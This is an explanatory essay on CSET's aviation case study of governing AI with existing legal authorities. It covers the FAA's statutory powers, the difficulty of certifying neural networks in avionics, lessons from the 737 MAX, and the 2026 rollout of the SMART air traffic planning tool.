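# CSET's Aviation Case Study on Governing AI with Existing Regulatory Powers

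## What the report asked and how it mapped legal powers

In July 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of whether American regulators can govern artificial intelligence with the legal powers they already hold. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) examines the question for one industry, commercial aviation, and one regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

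The study has four authors. Jack Corrigan was a senior research analyst at CSET, and Owen J. Daniels was its Andrew W. Marshall fellow. Lauren Kahn contributed as a senior research analyst before going on assignment to an office in the Department of Defense. Danny Hague was assistant director of external affairs and strategy. All four acknowledge that they worked as outsiders to aviation.

*Governing AI With Existing Authorities* appeared during a debate about who should oversee AI. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed an independent body to license companies that build the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Others wanted each existing agency to deal with AI in its own industry. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's one-page summary, *Key Takeaways from "Governing AI With Existing Authorities"*, presents the choice as whether federal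 agencies can use their existing authorities or the government needs new legal powers and perhaps a new oversight body. In Washington usage, "authorities" are the powers Congress has given an agency by statute.

Corrigan and colleagues favor existing agencies, "at least in the near term", because those agencies can act sooner and already employ people who know the industries. They do not treat the two approaches as mutually exclusive, and they concede that some systems, such as general chatbots, may not fall clearly under any agency.

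### Statute, regulation and guidance

American regulators work under several layers of rules. Congress passes statutes, and an agency can do only what a statute empowers it to do. Within that power, the agency writes regulations, which bind companies and individuals as law. It normally has to publish a proposed regulation and take public comment before issuing it, which is slow. The layer below regulations is guidance, the circulars, policy statements and handbooks in which an agency explains how to satisfy its rules. Guidance does not bind the public the way a regulation does, and an agency can revise it much faster.

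Pilot licensing has all three layers. In title 49 of the US Code, Congress gave the FAA the power to license pilots, an FAA regulation requires certain pilots to pass instrument proficiency checks, and an FAA advisory circular describes the training programme for airline pilots.

These layers determine who has to act when AI exposes a weakness. If the FAA lacks power over some use of AI, only Congress can grant it. If the FAA has the power but wrote its rules with conventional software in mind, it can rewrite them itself. The CSET study is most useful for distinguishing these two situations, which people often conflate when they argue about AI regulation.

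The FAA, part of the Department of Transportation, regulates civil aviation. It certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and operates the national air traffic control system. Hardly any of the law behind this work mentions AI, but it can still cover AI because Congress usually writes laws about an activity or a product without specifying the technology. Section 44505 of title 49, for example, lets the FAA's Administrator "develop, alter, test, and evaluate systems, procedures, facilities, and devices" for navigation and traffic control. A machine-learning program that helps controllers space arriving aircraft is a system under this provision, just as a radar computer was in the 1970s.

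Lawyers call this kind of statute technology-neutral; Corrigan and colleagues prefer "technology-agnostic". Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made the same point about consumer law in 2023: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes her remark in its 2024 survey of federal powers over AI.

Someone has to interpret broadly worded laws. For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, federal courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what such statutes mean. The Center for American Progress had warned, while the issue was still before the Court, that losing Chevron would make careful statutory groundwork more important. Corrigan and colleagues published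 a month after the ruling and do not discuss it. The omission probably matters little for aircraft certification, since the FAA's power to refuse a certificate to an unsafe aircraft plainly covers the aircraft's software. It matters much more where an agency's authority over AI depends on a stretched reading of an old law.

### The mapping procedure

Besides its findings about the FAA, the study offers a procedure for matching uses of AI to legal powers. The authors wanted something that a policymaker, a regulator or an outside researcher could follow, because they knew of no systematic process for people outside government. In aviation it ran like this:

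1. Choose a sector, then a part of that sector, then particular uses of AI. The authors listed industries likely to adopt AI, took transportation, narrowed it to aviation, and settled on aircraft onboard systems and air traffic control.
2. Find who is responsible, working down from the department to the agency to the office. Here that meant the Department of Transportation, then the FAA, then the FAA offices that handle each of the two uses.
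3. List the statutory powers on which each office's oversight rests.
4. Compare current regulations, policies and processes with what AI does, or soon may do, in that setting, and with the risks it brings.
5. Record the gaps, whether they lie in the powers or in the rules made under them.

Suppose a manufacturer adds a machine-learning component to the flight management system, which handles an aircraft's navigation and performance. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service approves the design of aircraft and their components under powers that Congress set out in chapter 447 of title 49. Its authority covers every technology built into a commercial aircraft, including this component. But the FAA's software certification practices did not address the quality of the data used to train a model, and a model trained on faulty data could put an aircraft in a hazardous situation. The FAA can close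 this gap in its rules without new legislation.

Corrigan and colleagues judged that the FAA has sufficient powers for both uses of AI but needs to update its rules on matters ranging from software assurance (the documented process for showing that safety-critical software does what it should) to pilot licensing and cybersecurity.

The early steps mostly take patience, since they involve looking things up in organisation charts and the US Code, which are public. Comparing the rules with the technology is much harder because it requires some knowledge of how AI systems fail and how FAA engineers apply their rules in practice. The report gives no test for when a power is broad enough or how serious a gap must be to count, so two careful teams could follow the same steps and produce different lists.

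The report also describes the procedure in reverse, using the example of an adviser to the Secretary of Transportation who wants to know how the department should approach AI. The adviser would start with the department's component agencies and ask what each one covers, where AI is appearing in those areas, what powers each agency has, and whether those powers extend to AI. These agencies would include the FAA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which administers motor vehicle safety standards.

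An official who starts from an agency's jurisdiction gets a full account of what that agency can do, but will never find a use of AI that no agency covers. A researcher who starts from uses of AI might find one, but has to choose a sector first, and a general-purpose model used in many sectors does not belong to any one of them. Corrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "inherently espouses a sector-based approach", so their mapping cannot settle whether that approach is the right one.

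### Where the exercise came from

The first Trump administration came up with the idea of asking agencies to list their powers over AI. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order required the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency budgets and rulemaking, to issue guidance on regulating AI, and required agencies with regulatory powers to review those powers and submit plans.

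The guidance came in November 2020 as memorandum M-21-06, about 16 months late. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave agencies until 17 May 2021 to submit their plans and post them online. Russell Vought, then the budget director, was at least as worried about too much regulation as about too little. He warned agencies against a "precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, and told them to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. The memo's template for agency plans has a section for existing rules that inhibit the development or sale of AI. Corrigan and colleagues kept the idea of an inventory but used it to find where oversight might fall short.

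The question in Vought's template is also narrower than the CSET report's. Vought wanted a list of statutes that let an agency issue regulations "specifically on the development and use of AI applications". An agency whose powers are all technology-neutral could read that literally and truthfully answer "none", which would give a misleading impression of what it can do.

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for the plans of 41 agencies in October and November 2022, about a year and a half after the deadline, and found only five (12 percent). These came from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development. For each agency, they checked the web address that the memo prescribed, searched the web and the agency's own site, and went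 through the government's AI publication library.

The percentage is less certain than it looks, because neither the order nor the memo made clear which agencies had to reply. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee, got no answer, and drew up the list of 41 agencies themselves. The count of five is more certain, but if anything it overstates how well the agencies responded, because the Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan and the development agency identified no statutory powers.

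HHS was the exception, naming 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI. It also listed more than 32 collections of AI-related information, 12 priority uses, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned actions. HHS had interpreted the question broadly, as the statutes covered subjects such as civil rights, education and safe industry practices and did not mention AI. Corrigan and colleagues cite this as the precedent for their own work and urge other agencies to follow HHS's example.

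The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, was among the 36 agencies with no published plan. Lawrence and colleagues find the missing plan notable, given how much the department regulates. CSET's 2024 work on aviation was largely work that the White House had assigned to the department four years earlier.

The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, took up the same unfinished task and also credit the HHS response as their inspiration. Their claim that only HHS complied with the memo is stronger than the Stanford count supports. Their survey is far wider than CSET's, with chapters on the White House and its offices, the Department of Labor, the Department of Education, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies, and more than 80 recommendations. It has no chapter on transportation, so the two studies hardly overlap.

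They also differ in method. The survey starts from agencies, lists the powers of each, and proposes ways to use them, which is roughly the reverse of CSET's procedure. It covers many agencies and offers a range of options, some of which its authors admit may not be worth pursuing. They did not assess how each proposal would fare in court. CSET examined a single agency in detail, including its offices, circulars and software standards, and could therefore see that a regulator with ample powers may still have rules that do not fit the technology. Both groups expect AI governance to rely heavily on existing law for now. The think tank holds more firmly that Congress will eventually have to legislate.

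### What one favourable case can show

Corrigan and colleagues write from the standpoint of an "informed but non-expert stakeholder" and say they have probably missed powers and regulatory tools that specialists would know. If they overlooked some of the FAA's powers, their main finding still stands, because the agency is better equipped than they thought. Overlooked limits would be a more serious problem. A court decision or a restriction elsewhere in the statutes could narrow a power that looks broad on the page, and a non-expert is as likely to miss a limit as a power. Some of the gaps they report could also be smaller than they seem, if the FAA addresses them in documents they did not read.

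A larger difficulty is that aviation is an unusually easy test of the method. CSET chose it because the industry already relies heavily on automation and because researchers have written a great deal about what goes wrong when it does. Those are good reasons for a first trial, but they also make the test easier. A single agency has clear jurisdiction over the industry and must certify every airliner before it can legally fly, so the agency can examine new technology before passengers depend on it. Employers, by contrast, can use a program to screen job applicants without first getting a federal certificate.

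Corrigan and colleagues nonetheless believe that their framework applies in "many, if not most" sectors where AI is likely to appear, and that other regulators will probably be in a similar position to the FAA. The first claim is easy to accept, since anyone can look up an agency's offices and statutes, but there is only a little evidence from other regulators to support the second. The HHS plan offers some support, though HHS was one of the few agencies to volunteer an answer and may have done so because it had plenty to list. The Center for American Progress found usable powers at every agency it examined, but it set out to find them and did not measure the legal risk.

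The FAA has enough legal power, but that is little evidence that an agency with a weaker statute and no right to inspect products before they go on sale does too. The report also found that the FAA did not appear to employ the AI experts it would need, and that nobody had yet settled how to test AI systems for safety. The FAA has overseen automated cockpits for decades and ought to be better placed than most regulators on both counts, so other agencies are more likely to share these problems than to share its broad powers.

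## AI on board aircraft: certification and pilot licensing

Corrigan and colleagues base their case about AI in the cockpit on two powers that chapter 447 of title 49 gives the FAA. The first is certifying aircraft. The agency approves the design and production, then certifies each finished aircraft as airworthy. The second is licensing pilots and approving the courses that train them, including the programme that manufacturers must develop for each new model.

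Both rest on a more general power. In *Don’t Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Corrigan and Daniels quote the FAA's responsibility for "prescribing minimum standards required in the interest of safety" for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances. They add that the power applies whether or not there is AI on board. In aviation law, an appliance is roughly any equipment used to operate or control an aircraft in flight, so the word covers avionics.

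The CSET study infers from this that the FAA "necessarily has jurisdiction over onboard AI systems". That is hard to dispute for equipment built into the aircraft when the FAA examines it.

The inference is weaker for some uses of AI. Airlines can use AI to dispatch flights or plan maintenance, and an aircraft's certificate does not establish whether those tools work well. A system that keeps learning in service raises a different problem, because it changes after the FAA has approved it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the agency signed in July 2024, the same month CSET published its study, says such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification. The FAA also considers the wider social effects of AI to be outside its authority. It would examine bias in a system that monitors pilots' health, for instance, only because a monitor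 that works better for some ethnic groups than for others is a safety defect.

### Why the software rules do not fit

The FAA's regulations for aircraft systems mostly leave the choice of technology open. They require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. In the roadmap, the FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for AI that has finished learning, but it calls its existing guidance on software and complex hardware "not adequate". The CSET paper, written by four people outside the agency, also finds the law sufficient and the guidance insufficient, and the FAA's agreement is the best support for that finding.

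Under the guidance, engineers give a function a design assurance level based on what would happen if it failed, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence. For software, the evidence follows the industry standard DO-178C. Corrigan and colleagues note that the process expects deterministic results, requirements that engineers can trace through the system, and repeatable tests across the typical range of inputs.

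Determinism is the least troublesome issue for certification. Corrigan and colleagues describe AI as "continuously learning and adapting", but the systems now reaching the FAA stop learning before installation. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Kyle Ford, an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, told an industry panel that a trained network is frozen: "Same input, same output every time". Ford has a commercial interest in the technology, but a network with fixed weights does perform the same calculation on the same numbers. The main concern is that two inputs that look identical to a pilot can differ slightly and produce different outputs.

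Traceability is a much bigger problem. In ordinary avionics, engineers break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and they can explain which code meets which requirement. With a trained network, the lowest level of that breakdown is the network itself, perhaps thousands of numerical weights that nobody wrote, and no reviewer can match a weight to a requirement.

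Neural networks are also harder to test. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, since a branch that never ran could contain an undetected fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage. And because the network's behaviour comes from its training data, somebody has to check the data, but the FAA's software process had no step for this.

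How much these problems matter depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, showed that a low-criticality learned system can meet every objective of the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how its developers work. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) puts the limit at level C, which researchers have reached for a few applications such as recognising runway signs. Above that level, the standard verification methods are inadequate. The CSET study does not distinguish between levels, so it overstates the problems for minor functions and, if anything, understates them for critical ones.

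### A neural network that looks for the runway

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) took a critical function through the early steps of certification in research for the FAA. In their hypothetical system, cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown. A neural network for each camera estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system combines the estimates, and the autopilot steers.

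The researchers began with a hazard assessment. Lost or incorrect steering during a landing could be catastrophic, so the function gets level A. They then wrote example requirements, starting with one for the system to compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. The next one down assigns that calculation to the network. The level below would describe the calculation method in ordinary software, but here it describes the training data, which must include all known variations in the images that could affect the output, other than deliberate attacks. The examples don't specify how accurate the angle must be, so a real applicant would have to settle that.

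The images came from a public Stanford collection, recorded in a flight simulator with one type of Cessna, one runway and a camera on the right wing. The main network was trained on 179,327 of them, covering morning, afternoon, overcast and night. On test images, its error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. A network trained only on morning images had an error score of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night. A conventional code review would find nothing wrong with either program, because the weakness appears only when someone sorts the test images by time of day.

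Paul and colleagues used an existing network from earlier researchers, who had kept it simple so that they could evaluate it with a software tool called Marabou. The network's scores therefore don't show what a commercial product could achieve. In flight tests with the FAA, a landing system from the company Daedalean identified runways that had not been in its training data, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, which summarises the company's own account.

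The safety argument uses three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual software evidence. Developers have to show that they specified the right behaviour (intent), that the product does what they specified (correctness), and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Innocuity is the hardest to show because a network has no separable extra parts to inspect. Paul and colleagues ask developers to list the ways the network could fail and to guard against each one, in the network's own requirements or in the equipment that receives its output. In their example, the flight management system has to announce a failure if all three readings disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check catches errors that make the readings differ, but three copies of the same network could all be wrong in the same way at night and still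 agree. The researchers concede that it is hard to prove that developers have found every failure condition.

It would be hard to establish trust in the system through flight testing alone, because showing that failures are rare takes so many hours. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/λ hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day for a year would log 365,000 hours. If none of them had a failure, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that failures occur less often than about once in 122,000 hours. The FAA handles more than 45,000 flights a day, which at one hour each would total 122,000 hours in under three days.

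*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that the FAA requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", its rarest probability class. No affordable test programme could demonstrate this by itself, so certification relies heavily on evidence about how engineers built the system.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a reason to question claims that a regulator has enough power. Boeing added new flight-control software, MCAS, to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crews could not keep the aircraft in the air, and 346 people died.

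Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, and pilots who already flew older 737s could move to the MAX without a simulator session. Investigators found that Boeing had introduced the system without giving crews adequate notice, training or guidance. Corrigan and colleagues connect this to the manufacturers' design philosophies. Airbus favours "hard" limits set by the automation, while Boeing had favoured "soft" limits that leave final authority with the pilot. MCAS departed from Boeing's approach by making it harder for pilots to override the system manually.

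The FAA had the legal power to prevent this by rejecting the design or demanding more training. But the law lets the agency delegate certification work to approved outsiders, often the manufacturer's employees, and Boeing staff did much of the work on the MAX. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group's report on the MAX left out MCAS. Watchdogs had warned for years that the FAA did not supervise its delegates properly.

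The FAA continues to delegate certification work to Boeing. In July 2026, at the end of an eight-month safety review, it let the company resume certifying newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). That authority covers individual aircraft leaving the factory, not the approval of new designs. The FAA's *N 8110.120* extends an interim policy on how to mark information from applicants as "safety critical" so that reviewers can identify it.

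MCAS was conventional, deterministic software whose code engineers could trace to requirements, so better software assurance for AI would not by itself prevent another disaster like the MAX's. The failures were in judging how dangerous the function was and in informing pilots and the FAA. AI makes those problems worse. The manual could have explained in a few pages what MCAS did and how to stop it. A manufacturer may be unable to do the same for a neural network, because its own engineers cannot say exactly when the network will go wrong. The FAA admits in its roadmap that analysts may not be able to identify an AI system's abnormal behaviour in advance, and instructors cannot rehearse a malfunction that nobody has identified. They can still teach pilots the conditions the system was built for, how it signals a fault and how to switch it off. For critical functions, the FAA could reasonably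 refuse to certify any system that does not make those three things clear.

Delegation also becomes riskier, because an agency short of AI specialists will be tempted to rely on the manufacturer's specialists. In its roadmap, the FAA planned to announce that it would be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel. Direct involvement is the right approach for now, if the agency has enough staff.

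Corrigan and colleagues want AI covered in the training for an airline pilot's certificate, airlines' crew-coordination courses, and the manufacturer's course for each aircraft. They also want pilots taught about automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated recommendation without enough checking. None of this needs a new statute, because FAA guidance already allows training providers to update their courses for new technology. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) supplies terms meant to align automation with the agency's policies on certification and pilot ratings, and it acknowledges that pilots' tasks and qualifications will change. These shared terms are useful, but they don't specify what airlines should teach.

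### What has come out since 2024

Under the roadmap's seven principles, the FAA would use aviation's existing safety requirements wherever they work, focus on safety, and treat AI as a computer rather than a person, so that responsibility stays with the designer. It would also handle systems that have finished learning separately from those that continue to learn, proceed in increments, begin with low-risk uses, and adopt industry standards where appropriate.

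The FAA planned to draft a policy statement by the end of 2024 telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early and to discuss a path to certification. It also planned to draft a memo listing technical considerations by then, and to produce papers setting out stable policy for particular uses in early 2026. The agency does not appear to have published the policy statement. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. The FAA may have shared a version privately with applicants, but that would not help companies still deciding whether to apply.

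The industry standard is late too. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that closed in April 2025, and EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, gives June 2026 as the committee's target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting papers to follow in mid-2027.

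Publishing the standard will settle less than its supporters hope. The first edition covers only systems that learn from labelled examples before installation, and only up to level C, so the runway-alignment system would not qualify. It also leaves out human factors, which is where the 737 MAX went wrong. The FAA may not adopt the standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency worries that it emphasizes how developers build a network over evaluation of the finished product. The FAA wants direct evidence on matters such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether its data cover all valid inputs. The night-time results in the runway study suggest that this concern is justified.

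The FAA has no general guidance, so it works through issue papers, each of which records how one applicant will satisfy the rules on one project. Collins Aerospace has gone furthest with this approach. It built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, which conventional software already did, in order to try out the certification process. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is only level D. After more than a year of discussion, the FAA approved an issue paper specifying the evidence needed to show compliance. The approval is a concrete step, although Cofer, one of the three authors who describe the project, works for Collins.

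It is still an agreement about evidence, and no one has publicly confirmed that an airliner is flying with the network. Nobody appears to have certified a neural network for a critical function on a commercial aircraft. But a looser definition of AI would include the latest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, which the FAA says already uses risk models developed through machine learning.

Issue papers let the FAA learn from real projects, but each one binds only its own applicant. A bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would push the agency to turn recurring subjects into stable policy. The FAA has less to base such policy on for critical systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, concludes that both assurance methods and certification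 processes need significant advances. One technique it assessed is run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the AI's output and can hand over to a backup. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the backup is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance.

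## AI in air traffic control, which the FAA both runs and regulates

In air traffic control, the other half of the CSET study, the FAA employs the controllers, develops or buys their equipment, and decides whether that equipment is fit for use. The powers that let the FAA govern AI in air traffic control also let it buy AI systems and approve them itself, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to persuade the FAA that its product is safe.

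The FAA has more than 14,000 controllers, and about 5,400 aircraft are in American airspace at any moment, according to Corrigan and colleagues. A command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, coordinates traffic nationally. Twenty-two regional centres handle aircraft at high altitude, approach facilities guide them into and out of the airspace around airports, and towers direct them on and near the runways.

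Controllers' most urgent job is separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart, because an error can cause a collision within minutes. The system also needs flow management, which means holding flights on the ground or rerouting them so that no part of the sky gets more traffic than its controllers can handle. A flow error usually causes delay, but it can also leave a controller with too many aircraft at once.

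### The uses CSET expected

Most of the uses Corrigan and colleagues foresaw are in flow management or research. AI could recommend routes and forecast demand for a given piece of airspace. It could also redraw sectors, the blocks of airspace the FAA assigns to controllers, as traffic and weather change. Redrawing sectors is the most delicate of these uses because it changes who is responsible for an aircraft.

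In 2023 the FAA commissioned a study of AI in collision-risk models. Collisions are so rare that real flights provide few examples to learn from. An AI model would therefore generate large numbers of artificial flights, including unusual combinations, and analysts would see how often they led to a potential collision. The resulting rate would depend heavily on how closely the artificial flights resembled real ones.

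Speech recognition could also turn radio exchanges into text for training, later analysis or live safety monitoring, and classifiers could search incident databases such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System for trends that analysts don't have time to find. A transcription mistake matters much more in live monitoring than in a training exercise, so the same software may need much more testing for live use.

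The case for using AI in air traffic control rests on strained staff and crowded radio frequencies. Corrigan and colleagues cite studies that attribute as many as 70% of aviation accidents to human factors such as communication and decision-making. That figure supports AI less than it seems to, because a tool that advises people still depends on their communication and decisions. Corrigan and colleagues also expect AI to add to controllers' mental workload at first.

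### What the law permits and what it requires

The study relies mainly on two sections of title 49. Section 44505 lets the FAA develop and test equipment, define how it must perform, and select what best serves the system's needs. Section 44506 covers training methods for controllers and research into their workload, including the effects of "computer-aided decision-making".

Both sections clearly cover AI, but the passages that Corrigan and colleagues cite don't set a test that an AI tool must pass or require the FAA to finish its research on controllers before putting a tool into service. Even if a court read section 44505 as requiring testing and evaluation, the FAA would still choose the tests.

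The FAA comes closer to commanding the use of automation in Order JO 7110.65Z, its 2021 manual of air traffic procedures, under which controllers should prefer automated procedures to others "when workload, communications, and equipment capabilities permit". This is sensible for conventional automation, but the conditions do not cover whether a particular output deserves trust, which is the harder question with AI.

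In the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, two months before the CSET study came out, Congress ordered an audit of all air traffic control systems dating from before 2000, according to the opening statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-144*. The audit had to assess their operational risk, functionality, security and compatibility with current and future technologies. Compatibility matters for AI because new software often needs data from old systems, but an audit of old equipment cannot show whether an AI tool gives good advice.

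The study argues convincingly that the FAA has enough power to govern AI, but it offers much less assurance that the FAA must use that power. This matters more in air traffic control because no outside applicant is waiting for the FAA to issue a certificate.

### A developer that certifies its own systems

According to CSET's aviation case study, some experts see a possible conflict of interest in the FAA's double role. The agency typically helps develop ground systems, such as radars and computers, and then certifies them as safe for the national airspace. It certifies equipment on aircraft but does not develop it. A system with parts on the ground and in the air has to go through both processes.

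The conflict can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. An agency that has announced a launch date and spent the money has reasons to judge its own system ready, and a delay would embarrass the same leaders who must approve it. The FAA's dependence on outside expertise, already a problem in aircraft certification, adds to the difficulty, and critics accuse the agency of being too close to the companies it regulates.

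No current rule clearly addresses how opaque a system may be when controllers rely on it. Corrigan and colleagues also cite studies that raised concerns about automation bias before controllers used AI, given their workload and time pressure. They want training to emphasise what an AI tool cannot do. Training would help, but even a well-trained controller has little time to question a recommendation while handling a dozen aircraft.

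The FAA's equipment is another weakness. Computers have helped controllers since the 1960s and 1970s. In 2018 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was struggling to integrate newer systems. FedScoop's *Floppy disks and aging software* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has called the FAA's ageing technology "unsustainable".

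### SMART

The FAA tested these concerns in practice on 21 September 2026, when it began limited use of an AI-supported planning tool around Washington's three main airports. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), draws on some 200 sources of data, which cover the weather and the movement of aircraft as well as staffing levels among controllers. It identifies likely congestion early enough for staff to consider changes hours or days ahead (Ryan 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*).

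The FAA now closes airspace affected by weather in large rectangular blocks, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. It hopes SMART will, for example, give planners a clearer picture of storms, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

Air Space Intelligence, a startup, developed SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract that the FAA awarded in June 2026. The contract covers more than SMART, though news reports often give the full sum as the tool's price. SMART launched about three months after the award. The company may already have had much of the software ready, but the FAA still had little time to test it with the people who would use it.

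*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how the FAA uses SMART. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, which passes them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to adopt the recommendations. SMART does not steer aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping them safely apart.

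This design is sound because a bad recommendation has to get past several people before it affects a flight, but it doesn't prevent every problem. For example, if SMART predicts that a gap between two thunderstorms will stay open and planners send a stream of aircraft through it, controllers will have to turn all of those aircraft at short notice if the gap closes early. Reviewers can also miss errors by relying on each other, since a local manager may assume that the specialists in Washington have already checked the forecast, and the specialists may assume that a local manager will catch anything odd.

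### The missing safety review

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, called for SMART's suspension on the day it launched. He objected to the FAA using his constituents as "guinea pigs", and said he had heard that controllers had not helped develop SMART or been trained on it before it arrived at local airports. *Beyer Warned of FAA AI Safety Risks Weeks Before Nationwide Aviation Disruption* (Gatz, 2026) collects his objections. The area was already sensitive because a midair collision near Reagan National had killed 67 people in January 2025.

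The FAA answered that its staff review every recommendation. Beyer also spoke to the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, and said the "good conversation" had eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. But a week later, Beyer joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking the FAA to pause the tool.

Their letter of 9 October, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, is the best guide to the checks that should have taken place. The lawmakers had seen no safety evaluation or test report. They asked whether the FAA had formally approved the system for operation, a step called an In-Service Decision, and which official had approved it. They requested the signed document from a Safety Risk Management evaluation, in which the Air Traffic Organization, the FAA branch that runs air traffic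 control, examines the hazards of a change. They also asked whether anyone had waived or shortened a step to meet the launch date.

The most specific requirements in the letter come from outside aviation law. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. An agency using such AI must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment with independent review, and train the operators. The lawmakers wanted either the paperwork for those steps or the written determination that SMART did not need them. SMART is a planning tool that only makes recommendations, but those recommendations exist to change where aircraft go. The FAA would therefore have a weak argument for skipping the review if it claimed that SMART does not control anything.

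The budget office's memo sets AI-specific rules for the government's own systems without a new statute. But the agencies it covers largely police themselves, and the letter suggests that outsiders have difficulty finding out whether they have complied.

No safety review of SMART appears to be public. The FAA may have carried one out, and it has procedures for doing so. The lawmakers asked for answers by 19 October, but the agency did not address their questions about testing and training when it announced the tool's national expansion on 10 November.

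SMART expanded to all 22 regional centres about 50 days after the Washington launch. The lawmakers had understood that the expansion would follow a 90-day evaluation, which would have run until 20 December. An agency can reasonably end a trial early if the results are clear, but it should publish them and the standard it judged them by.

### What the results can show

The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in the 50 days between its launch and its expansion, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That comes to about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons in total, from fewer than four flights a day. These savings are useful for a limited trial, but they are a small basis for a national programme, and they don't show whether the tool is safe.

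The agency also credits SMART with cutting 42 minutes from a flight between Tampa and Dallas. A direct route between those cities doesn't pass near Washington, so either the FAA was using the tool more widely during the trial or the flight came after the expansion.

To judge SMART's safety, an outsider would need to know how many recommendations it made, how many the staff rejected, and why. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the advice was excellent or that nobody was checking it. The FAA could find out which by giving staff some deliberately flawed recommendations in a simulator and counting how many they caught. Section 44506 covers this kind of research. The October letter asks whether the agency records overrides, and whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it.

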